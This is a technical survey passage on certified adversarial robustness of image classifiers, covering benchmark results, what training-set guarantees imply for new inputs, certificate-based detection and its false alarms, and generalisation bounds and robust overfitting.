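| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% |

All of the 2026 figures may be slightly optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. SortNet's lead at 8/255 suggests that part of the difficulty at that radius comes from ReLU networks and the bounds used to train them. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations there.

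MNIST is much closer to zero certified error. AD-CERT certifies 98.53% of test images at ε = 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3. Retuned IBP certifies 94.00% at 0.3, and Kaulen and colleagues think IBP-based methods have probably reached their limit on this benchmark.

### How much of the recent progress is real

Researchers usually present a new method with one carefully tuned network and compare it with published figures for older methods, which may have been tuned less carefully. Kaulen and colleagues tuned all the methods in the same way, using an automatic search that tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark. These settings included the learning rate, the number of training passes and the weight of the IBP term. They then compared the best trade-offs the search found between clean and certified accuracy.

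After retuning, most of the apparent progress in certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 disappeared. IBP reached 35.35%, and MTL-IBP reached 35.27% with about 3 percentage points more clean accuracy. When high clean accuracy mattered most, the older methods gave the best certified accuracy. AD-CERT's 35.84% is 0.49 points above retuned IBP. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant, because repeated training runs with the same settings can vary by that much.

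At smaller radii, the newer methods have a larger advantage than earlier papers reported. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one retuned IBP network had 71.40% clean and 55.54% certified accuracy, compared with 81.96% and 64.11% for retuned SABR. On TinyImageNet, retuning raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from a previous best of 27.73% to 30.67%, a bigger gain than AD-CERT or CC-Dist had made over 27.73%.

Older methods also improved when training gave more weight, for longer, to ordinary cross-entropy on clean images. For CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that combines IBP with tighter linear bounds, certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 53.97% to 59.86% and clean accuracy from 71.52% to 76.78%. Its earlier settings had restricted the network more than certification required.

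## What does a guarantee on training data prove about a new input?

A zero-loss guarantee proves something about a new input only if that input lies in the perturbation ball of a training example. On the standard image datasets, almost no test image does. For any other input, running a verifier on the trained network can prove that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

### What follows by logic

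Suppose training has succeeded, and the network provably predicts $y_i$ throughout the ball of radius ε around every training example $x_i$. If a new input $x$ lies at a distance $d$ of at most ε from $x_i$, the network predicts $y_i$ on $x$ and on every perturbation of $x$ no larger than $\varepsilon - d$, because those stay in the same ball. For example, if ε = 0.1 and $d$ = 0.06, the guarantee covers perturbations of $x$ only up to size 0.04. The guarantee does not establish that $x$ belongs to class $y_i$, so the prediction could still be wrong.

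If $x$ lies outside every ball, the guarantee is compatible with any prediction. For example, a classifier could give $y_i$ a score of 1 and every other class 0 throughout the ball around $x_i$, but at every other input give the score of 1 to the class listed after the true one, labeling cats as deer. Its worst-case hinge loss would be zero at every training example, but it would be wrong everywhere outside the balls. Another classifier could agree with it inside the balls and be right everywhere else. Both have zero loss, so we can't tell from the zero loss alone which one we have.

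This classifier jumps at the edges of the balls, but a real ReLU network can make the same mistakes on any chosen photograph outside them. The bump network from the previous section has zero certified hinge loss on its training set. If a photograph of a cat is more than 2ε from every training image, we can add a bump around its ball that raises the score for "deer". If the bumps are steep enough, the new bump is zero on all the training balls, so IBP still certifies every training image. IBP also proves that the network classifies the cat as a deer throughout the cat's ball. We could add as many wrong answers as we like, as long as the new balls don't overlap.

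Practical networks do much better than such a network on new images, but how much better has to be measured. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). It withstood the attack on 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. Another network, trained on the test images as well, withstood the attack on 99.99% of the test images. A network that does well on both sets therefore exists, but training for robustness on the training set alone did not produce one.

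### How far test images are from training images

Yang and colleagues also measured how far each test image is from the training set in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their main figures give the distance to the nearest training image of a different class, but whether a guarantee covers a test image depends on the nearest training image of any class. In a second experiment, they gave all images random labels and measured the distance to the nearest training image with a different random label. This approximates the distance to the nearest training image of any class because, with ten classes, about nine tenths of the training images remain in the comparison.

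| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, different class | Smallest distance, random labels | Average distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.290 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 0.098 | 0.475 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.271 |

Even the smallest distances with random labels are about three times ε. The experiment would miss a test image inside a training ball only if the two images happened to get the same random label, which has a one in ten chance. If three test images had been inside three different training balls, the chance of missing all three would have been one in a thousand. So the guarantee on the training set covers at most a handful of test images, and quite possibly none.

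The distances are large because the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the difference at the one pixel where they differ most. Two handwritten sevens can look alike and still differ by 0.9 at a pixel on the edge of a stroke, where one has ink and the other has background.

A larger ε wouldn't help much. Balls around differently labelled training images start to overlap once ε reaches half the smallest distance between such images. Yang and colleagues put that distance at 0.737 for MNIST, 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and 0.094 for SVHN, so ε has to stay below about 0.37, 0.11 and 0.05. (The SVHN figure excludes three bad examples, including an image that appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5.) The average test image's distance from the training data is two to six times these limits.

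The same measurements show that no two training balls with different labels overlap at the usual radius of 0.031. They cover all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the smallest distance between training images from different classes is 0.212, well above 2 × 0.031.

The guarantee does cover test images that are practically copies of training images, but those are hardly new inputs. In Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, the smallest distance between test and training images with random labels was 0.000, so the test set contains at least one such copy.

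A new image often belongs to a different class from the nearest training image, so the guarantee can't be reliably extended by assuming that the two classes match. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*. Measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the nearest training image had the wrong class for 21.08% of MNIST test images and 81.77% of CIFAR-10 test images. (Their table labels these figures as accuracy, but the text treats them as error rates. The same column lists 95.47% for CIFAR-100, which is implausibly high for the accuracy of comparing pixels.) Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, so the class of the nearest training image is a poor guide to the class of a new photograph.

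### Why more training data fills the gaps slowly

With enough training images, every natural image would lie in some training ball, but the balls could still miss most of the *perturbed* versions of natural images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) prove this in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, under the common assumption that natural data lies on a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible inputs.

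Suppose the surface is a flat sheet, and a new image on it is a distance $a$ from the nearest training example. A perturbation of size ε at right angles to the sheet moves the image to $\sqrt{a^2+\varepsilon^2}$ from that example. This is more than ε unless $a$ is zero, so the perturbed image is outside the ball. In high dimensions, nearly all directions point away from the sheet.

If training examples on a two-dimensional sheet in $d$ dimensions form a grid just dense enough for their ℓ2 balls to cover the sheet, the balls contain at most a fraction $\pi/d$ of the points within ε of the sheet. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels ($d = 784$), that limit is 0.4%. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) points out that an attack confined to the training balls therefore never reaches most of the region where a network has to be robust.

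A classifier's behavior between the training balls can greatly affect how many training examples it needs. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare a classifier known only to be correct on its training balls with one that always copies the label of the nearest training example. They construct data on two parallel sheets of dimension $k$ for which the classifier known only to be correct on the balls needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training examples to guarantee correct predictions within ε of the data. For $k = 20$, that is over a thousand times as many. The nearest-example classifier's advantage depends on dense training data, and Park and colleagues' results show that CIFAR-10 is far from dense enough.

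### Certificates without labels

The training guarantee proves almost nothing about a new input, but the verifier can still check that input. Certifying a training example requires lower bounds on the margins of the correct class. The correct class of a new input is unknown, so Wong and Kolter compute the same bounds for the class the network predicts. They prove (Corollary 2) that if these bounds are positive at radius ε, the input cannot be an adversarial example.

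In the corollary, an input $x$ is adversarial if the network misclassifies it but correctly classifies some original $x^*$ within ε of it. Because $x^*$ is within ε of $x$, a certificate around $x$ also covers $x^*$. The network then gives both inputs the same class, so if it classifies $x^*$ correctly, it also classifies $x$ correctly.

This turns the verifier into a detector that accepts inputs with a certificate and flags the rest. Wong and Kolter describe it as having zero false negatives, meaning that it never accepts an adversarial example in the sense just defined. Three kinds of error remain possible:

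- The network may have been wrong about the original too. The definition then doesn't count $x$ as adversarial, and the detector may accept it.
- The attacker may have changed the image by more than ε, or in a way that the norm doesn't capture.
- The detector may flag a harmless input.

A detector that flags every input has zero false negatives, so the certificate is useful only if the detector also accepts most ordinary inputs. Wong and Kolter don't report how often their detector flags clean test images, but their error rates bound this share. The certified error is the share of images without a certificate for their correct class. Some of these images have no certificate at all, and the detector flags them. The rest have a certificate for a wrong class, and their share can't exceed the clean error. The share of flagged images therefore lies between the certified error minus the clean error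 and the certified error itself.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Clean error | Certified error | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.80% | 5.82% | 4.0% to 5.8% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.90% | 14.1% to 21.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 21.73% | 34.53% | 12.8% to 34.5% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 20.38% | 40.67% | 20.3% to 40.7% |

The conventionally trained MNIST network has a clean error of 1.07% and a certified error of 100%, so the detector would flag at least 98.9% of clean images. Certified training matters at test time because it makes certificates available for new inputs, even though its guarantee on the training set doesn't extend to them.

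A verifier can also report the largest radius at which it can certify the prediction. Wong and Kolter found this radius for each MNIST test image in five or six steps of a standard root-finding method. It was typically about 0.1 for correctly classified images after robust training and 0.007 after ordinary training. Misclassified images tended to have smaller radii, so a large radius is some evidence that a prediction is right, but it isn't proof, because a verifier can also certify a wrong prediction, such as "deer" for the cat.

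### Correct, robust and certified

Four claims about a prediction are easy to confuse:

- **Correct:** the predicted class is the true one.
- **Robust:** the prediction is the same throughout the perturbation ball, whether or not it is correct.
- **Certified robust:** a verifier has proved that the prediction is robust.
- **Certified robust and correct:** a verifier has proved it, and the predicted class is the true one.

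The two-unit network from earlier, used here with invented labels, gives an example of each. Its margin is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both units are active, and it predicts the first class when the margin is positive. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, the margin at the input exceeds the true minimum margin by 0.8 and the IBP bound by 1.2.

| Input | True class | Margin | True minimum | IBP bound | Strongest description |
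|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.2) | first | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | correct, but not robust |
| (1, 0) | first | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | correct and robust, but not certified by IBP |
| (3, 0) | second | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | certified robust, but wrong |
| (1, 0.4) | first | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | certified robust and correct |

The wrong prediction at (3, 0) has the largest certified margin of the four. More extreme still, a classifier that gives every image the same class is robust at every input and every radius, so a detector based on certificates would never flag anything. With ten equally common classes, the classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

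Only the first three columns are available for an unlabelled input, so a verifier can establish the third claim but never the fourth. Certified accuracy usually refers to the fourth, so researchers need labelled test images to compute it. Terminology varies between papers. Yang and colleagues call a classifier "astute" at an input if it is both robust and correct there. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, use "verified robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified.

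### Why harmless inputs raise alarms

Loose bounds cause some false alarms. IBP flags the input (1, 0) in the table, although no allowed perturbation changes its class. A complete verifier would accept it.

But even a complete verifier raises false alarms, as Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*. The verifier checks every point within ε of the input it receives. Only the points that could have been the original input matter for deciding whether the received input is adversarial, and the verifier can't distinguish those points from the rest.

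An attacker can exploit this caution. Suppose the clean input is (1, 0), which a complete verifier accepts at radius 0.2. The attacker moves it to (0.8, −0.2), where the margin is 0.2, so the prediction is still correct. But the ball around the new point contains inputs with margins down to −0.6, so the verifier has to flag it, which stops the system from using the correct prediction.

A certificate at twice the radius prevents this. Every point within ε of an input the attacker can reach is within 2ε of the clean input, so if the prediction is constant out to 2ε, a complete verifier will accept every perturbed version. The same is true of IBP, because its bounds never get looser when the box shrinks. However, fewer inputs qualify at the larger radius. Doubling the radius lowered FI-ODE's certified accuracy on MNIST by 14 percentage points.

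The factor of two also appears in a general result about detection. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a robust detector at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is similarly robust at ε/2 and never rejects an input. Suppose the original system accepts a clean input, classifies it correctly, and never accepts a wrong prediction within ε of it. Given a version of that input perturbed by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the perturbed version for an input that the original system accepts, and returns the system's prediction for it. The search succeeds because the clean input is in range. Any input it finds is within ε of the clean input, so the prediction is correct.

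The search would take far too much computation in practice, but it gives a way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr looked at 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. Flagging suspicious inputs is therefore not an easy alternative to classifying them robustly.

### The cost of abstaining

A system that uses certificates at test time returns a prediction when certification succeeds and abstains otherwise. When it abstains, a fallback such as a human reviewer or a slower program has to handle the input. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) notes that the right fallback depends on the application. A spam filter can put a doubtful message aside, but a car that has to detect obstacles needs an answer immediately.

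The fallback would be used often even without an attacker. AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 has a clean accuracy of 79.21% and a certified accuracy of 65.08%, so by the same reasoning as in the table of flagged images, it would abstain on between 14% and 35% of clean test images.

Those certificates also came from a verifier that is too slow for many uses. Mangal and colleagues report that leading verifiers could need as much as five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on a small network trained on attacks. At test time, they favour certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, which can be computed in advance. Switching to a faster verifier after training can leave few or no inputs certified. The MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 had no certificates under IBP, so a system that relied on IBP would abstain on nearly every input.

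An attacker can also target the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues showed that someone who can tamper with a network's training can later make the verifier fail on most inputs, even though the network looked normal during evaluation. In their experiments, certified robustness fell by up to 95 percentage points, and the existing defences they tried had little or no effect. The remaining certificates are still valid, but the attack denies service by sending nearly all the work to the fallback. If reviewers can handle the 14% of inputs that a system normally passes on, an attack that makes it abstain on everything multiplies their workload by about seven. They then have to work through a backlog, leave inputs unanswered or accept predictions without certificates.

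All of this assumes that the verifier's code is correct. Tobler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an earlier Lipschitz certifier could declare some outputs robust at any radius when they were not. The mathematics was sound, but a programming error broke the guarantee of zero false negatives. Their replacement has a machine-checked proof that the program itself is correct.

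## What can be inferred statistically about unseen data?

If new inputs come from the same distribution as a set of held-out examples, the share of those examples with a certificate gives a useful lower bound on certified accuracy for new inputs. Bounds calculated from the training set are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, even when every training example has a certificate.

### What a shared distribution adds

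Researchers usually assume that training examples and future inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A statistical guarantee is then a bound on the network's robust error, which is the probability that a new example from that distribution has a misclassified input somewhere in its perturbation ball. The bound limits how often the network fails on new examples, but doesn't show whether it classifies any particular one correctly.

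Even if the training examples and new examples come from the same distribution, the training error isn't a fair estimate of the error on new examples, because training picks the network for doing well on the training examples. It would be a fair estimate if someone had fixed the network before collecting the training set. The bump network, for example, is certified on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images but fails on almost every new one.

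### A generalisation bound for robust loss

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, correct for this selection by measuring how flexible the set of candidate networks is. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of networks that training could return, and take a loss between 0 and 1, such as the clipped hinge loss. Write $\tilde R(f)$ for the average worst-case loss over the distribution and $\tilde R_n(f)$ for the average over the $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every network in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

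$$\tilde R(f) \;\le\; \tilde R_n(f) + 2\,\mathfrak R + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The robust loss on new data is at most the robust loss on the training data, plus a term that grows with the flexibility of the model class, plus a term that allows for an unrepresentative training set. Zero worst-case loss on the training set removes the first term. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is only 0.018, so the bound depends almost entirely on the flexibility term.

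This charge uses the Rademacher complexity,

$$\mathfrak R = \frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\tilde\ell_i(f)\Big],$$

where $\tilde\ell_i(f)$ is the worst-case loss at example $i$ and each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. It measures how well the best-matching network can have high losses on the examples marked +1 and low losses on those marked −1. If no network in $\mathcal F$ can match random marks, the complexity is close to zero.

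Nobody can compute the worst-case loss of a large network, so Yin and colleagues also prove a version of their bound for networks with one hidden layer that uses a certified loss, based on the certificate of Raghunathan and colleagues. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) criticizes results of this type because they don't bound the gap between robust training error and robust test error. The criticism is correct, but it matters less for a zero-loss guarantee. If every training example has a certified margin above a chosen threshold, the bound's training term is zero, and the remaining terms bound the true robust error.

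### Why the bound is too loose for large networks

Suppose $\mathcal F$ contains bump networks and no two training balls overlap. For any pattern of coin tosses, some network has a loss of 1 on every example marked +1 and a loss of 0 on every example marked −1. About half the examples are marked +1, so $\mathfrak R$ is 1/2. For 50,000 examples, the upper bound on the robust loss on new data is then 0 + 1 + 0.018, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

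Limiting the size of the weights makes $\mathcal F$ less complex, but requiring robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations adds complexity. For a linear classifier whose weight vector has length at most $W$, Yin and colleagues show that perturbations can add as much as $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$ to the complexity, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This is because a perturbation can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which can be as large as $W\sqrt d$. Limiting that sum directly removes the factor of $\sqrt d$.

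For ReLU networks, the complexity of the worst-case margins is provably at least a constant times $r\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, where $r$ limits the product of the layers' largest stretch factors. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.0078. Seven layers that each stretch vectors by up to 3 give $r = 2{,}187$, so $r\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 17. A bound based on this complexity exceeds 1 unless the margins are similarly large or the constant is tiny. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) calls the existing bounds vacuous in many settings.

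A network with a vacuous bound can still do well on unseen data. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that infinitely many large networks combine near-zero robust training error with good robustness on new data, if the classes are well separated and the perturbations are small enough. The proof constructs these networks but doesn't show that training finds them.

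### Robust learning can need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that some tasks need far more examples for robust classification than for ordinary classification. Their main setting has two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each input is $y\theta^*$ plus independent Gaussian noise in each of $d$ coordinates. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise has a standard deviation σ of up to a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$.

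One labelled example is enough to classify clean inputs with 99% accuracy. The classifier's weight vector is the example multiplied by its label. Each weight is mostly noise, but over many coordinates the noise largely cancels and the signal adds up to about $d$.

A perturbation prevents this cancellation because it can push every coordinate against the sign of its weight. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. While noise still dominates the weights, the perturbation lowers the score by roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. This drop stays below the signal $d$ only if $n$ exceeds about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

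Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice, up to a constant factor, and that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm can get robust error appreciably below 50%, regardless of its model or running time. A robust classifier exists when $\varepsilon$ is small, so the only obstacle is the shortage of data.

In their second setting, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is much easier than CIFAR-10. In their experiments, adding a rounding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number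 of examples it needed.

These distributions are simplified, and the theorems don't give a required number of photographs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for the same two kinds of data, extra examples can widen the difference in clean error between robustly and ordinarily trained models before narrowing it.

### Robust learning can need a different kind of learner

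A learner is proper if it always returns a member of a fixed class of functions. Ordinary training is proper because it fixes an architecture and returns one setting of its parameters. A majority vote over several networks may lie outside the class, so a learner that returns such a vote is improper.

The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Without perturbations, a finite VC dimension guarantees that minimising training error works, given enough examples. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 for which every proper learner fails when inputs can be perturbed, even though the class contains a function with zero robust error.

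The construction starts from points whose balls don't overlap, all with the true label +1. Each function outputs +1 everywhere except at no more than one point per ball, where it outputs −1. No two functions output −1 at the same point, so the VC dimension is at most 1. But for every possible set of balls, some function fails on exactly those balls.

A learner can choose a function with no private points in the training balls, but this gives it no information about the other balls. For any number $m$ of examples, Montasser and colleagues build a class of this kind in which every proper learner has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The class has to exclude the function that answers +1 everywhere, because that function would be perfect, but an improper learner can still return it.

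They also prove that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of perturbations, although the number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. The class in their counterexample is artificial and isn't evidence that neural networks behave this way, but it does show that a finite VC dimension isn't enough to justify minimising robust training error.

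### Robust overfitting

Yin and colleagues cite about 96% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on test images, a gap much like the one Yang and colleagues measured. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust test error reached a minimum during training and then rose, while robust training error kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

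| Dataset | Norm and radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Robust test error on CIFAR-10 was lowest shortly after the algorithm first reduced its step size, about halfway through training. After that, moving the attack loss closer to zero made the network less robust on new images. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a test on clean images alone would have missed the problem.

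Stopping training early avoids most of the rise in robust test error. With a smaller network, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, almost equal to the 46.7% of the version that did best on the test set. Early stopping also made plain PGD training as good as TRADES, which had seemed a clear improvement. The published TRADES error of 43.4% came from a network saved early, and it rose to 50.6% when training continued.

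Larger networks had lower minimum and final errors, but a gap remained between the two. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network reduced the minimum error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

### Causes and remedies

Researchers haven't agreed on one cause of the gap between robust training and test loss. In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) split this gap into two parts. The first is the ordinary overfitting that would occur on a fixed set of attacked images. The second, which is never negative, arises because the attacks during training target a network fitted to one particular training set, so a different training set would have led to different attacks. The proof assumes that the network and the attack are in a kind of equilibrium, which holds for convex losses but not necessarily for neural networks.

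*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists other explanations, including label noise and the distribution of losses across examples, and also analyzes the features that classes share. It finds that the effect is much weaker at ε = 2/255 than at larger radii.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. Its attack searches for the input with the most negative margin instead of the one with the highest training loss. This change eliminated robust overfitting in its experiments.

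More data has helped too. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which an ordinary classifier labelled automatically. Using these with early stopping reduced robust test error to 40.2%. None of the other remedies they tried improved significantly on early stopping. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) makes the general case for unlabelled examples, which help because checking whether a prediction stays constant over a ball doesn't require a label.

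Images from a generative model can serve the same purpose if they are realistic and correctly labeled. But they don't count towards $n$ in a statistical bound, because they are drawn from the generator's distribution, not the real one.

The gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data has narrowed but not closed. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* puts robust accuracy after later remedies at around 80% on training data and 60% on test data. By 2025, a network of the same depth and width as Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 67.31% of test images under AutoAttack, so the architecture had not limited the earlier results.

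### Whether certified training overfits

It is still unclear whether certified training shows the same gap, because the main comparisons report certified accuracy only on held-out images. There is reason to expect a smaller gap, because interval bounds restrict a network strongly and may leave it too little flexibility to overfit much. Strong penalties on the weights also restrict a network, and Rice and colleagues found that they made training and test errors match, though at a worse level.

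Kaulen and colleagues included a penalty on the absolute values of the weights in their search because it had helped certified training before. That benefit might be a sign of overfitting without the penalty, but the penalty also narrows the intervals directly, since IBP multiplies each radius by the weights' absolute values. Running the same verifier on the training and test sets would show whether a given network overfits.

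### A bound from held-out examples

Held-out examples avoid the problem of selection. Suppose a verifier certifies 6,000 of 10,000 held-out examples for their correct class. If the network was fixed before anyone looked at these examples, each one is an independent trial with the same unknown probability $p$ of success. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share $\hat p$ can exceed $p$ by chance:

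$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$, which is 0.0122 for 10,000 examples. With 95% confidence, the certified accuracy on the distribution is therefore at least 60% − 1.2% = 58.8%. The calculation doesn't involve the network's size, training method or training loss. An exact binomial calculation would give a slightly higher bound, about 59.2%.

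| Held-out examples | Share certified | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 56.1% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 58.8% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 59.6% |

The first row matters because complete verifiers are slow, which limits how many test images they can check. De Palma's certified accuracies, for example, come from 500 test images, so each could be more than five percentage points too high by chance.

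Held-out data can also be used to estimate how often certified predictions are correct, which a certificate for an unlabelled input does not show. Suppose the verifier certifies another 300 of the 10,000 examples for a wrong class. Of the 6,300 examples with a certificate, 95.2% are then certified for the correct class. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 95% confident that a certified prediction for a new, unperturbed input has at least a 93.7% chance of being correct.

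### Tuning on the test set

The bound fails if someone used the held-out examples to choose the network. Among many networks with equal true accuracy, the one with the best test result probably scored above its true accuracy by chance.

If the candidates are fixed in advance, one correction is to divide the 5% risk equally among them. With 300 networks, each has a risk of 0.05/300. The amount to subtract rises from 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points, so a best result of 60% still guarantees 57.9%. This simple correction doesn't apply when earlier test results determine which settings to try next, as in most automatic searches.

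In their main comparison, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is usual in the field, so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the tuning for CIFAR-10 using a validation set of a random 20% of the training images. The resulting trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy were always worse than those from tuning on the test set at ε = 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that published results substantially overestimate how well these methods generalise.

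The comparison may overstate the effect of tuning. Holding out 20% of the 50,000 training images leaves 40,000, and unless the final networks were retrained on the full set, some of the loss in accuracy could come from having less data. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, using the test set instead of a validation set to choose when to stop training improved the result by only 0.2 percentage points. But that experiment chose among versions of one network, so chance could inflate the result less than when choosing among hundreds of settings.

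### Distribution shift

The held-out bound applies only to the distribution that produced the held-out examples. If a tenth of future photographs come from a new camera and the network has no correct certificates on them, the lower bound falls from 58.8% to 0.9 × 58.8% = 52.9%. Calculating such a correction requires knowing how much the inputs will change.

If the data distribution shifts, each certificate on a new image remains valid, but the share of images certified for the correct class may change. Unlabelled images can reveal some shifts. If 63% of held-out images had a certificate for some class and only 45% of a large batch of new images do, the distribution has probably changed. This comparison would not detect a shift that leaves the share the same.

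### Losses that aim at future data

Bennouna and colleagues try to bound the loss on future data during training. Their holistic robust loss is the highest average loss over a set of distributions around the training data. Three parameters determine the set:

- $\mathcal N$ contains the perturbations allowed at test time.
- α is the share of training examples that an attacker may have replaced.
- $r$ limits how much the future frequencies of different inputs may differ from those in the training set, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

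When α and $r$ are zero, this is the ordinary average worst-case loss. A positive $r$ gives more weight to examples with high losses and some weight to the worst possible input, even if that input isn't in the training set.

They prove that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-rn+O(1)}$, every network's loss on perturbed future data is simultaneously no larger than its holistic loss. The theorem assumes that the clean examples are independent draws from one distribution, that attackers have replaced less than a fraction α of them, and that test perturbations stay strictly inside $\mathcal N$. The loss and the set of possible inputs must also be bounded.

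The loss here is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If a network has zero worst-case error on the training set but misclassifies some possible input, and α is negligible, its holistic loss is $1-e^{-r}$. With $r = 0.1$, this would limit robust error on future data to about 9.5%.

This can't be right for the bump network, which also has zero training error but fails on nearly all new images. The explanation lies in the constant hidden in $O(1)$. In the finite-sample version, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most

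$$\left(\frac4\rho\right)^{M} e^{-rn},$$

where $M$ is the number of balls of radius ρ needed to cover all possible data. The set $\mathcal N$ has to exceed the real perturbations by ρ, so ρ can't be larger than the training radius. With ρ = 8/255, $r = 0.1$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the formula is informative only if $M$ is below about 1,000. But Yang and colleagues' distances suggest that hardly any two CIFAR-10 images fit in one such ball, so covering the training images alone would take nearly 50,000. The theorem holds for every possible network, so it becomes useful only when the training data nearly covers the distribution.

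The training algorithm also only approximates the holistic loss. It finds perturbations with PGD and uses the worst example in the current batch instead of the worst possible input. Both approximations can make the computed loss too low. The experiments on robust overfitting set α to zero, which the theorem excludes.

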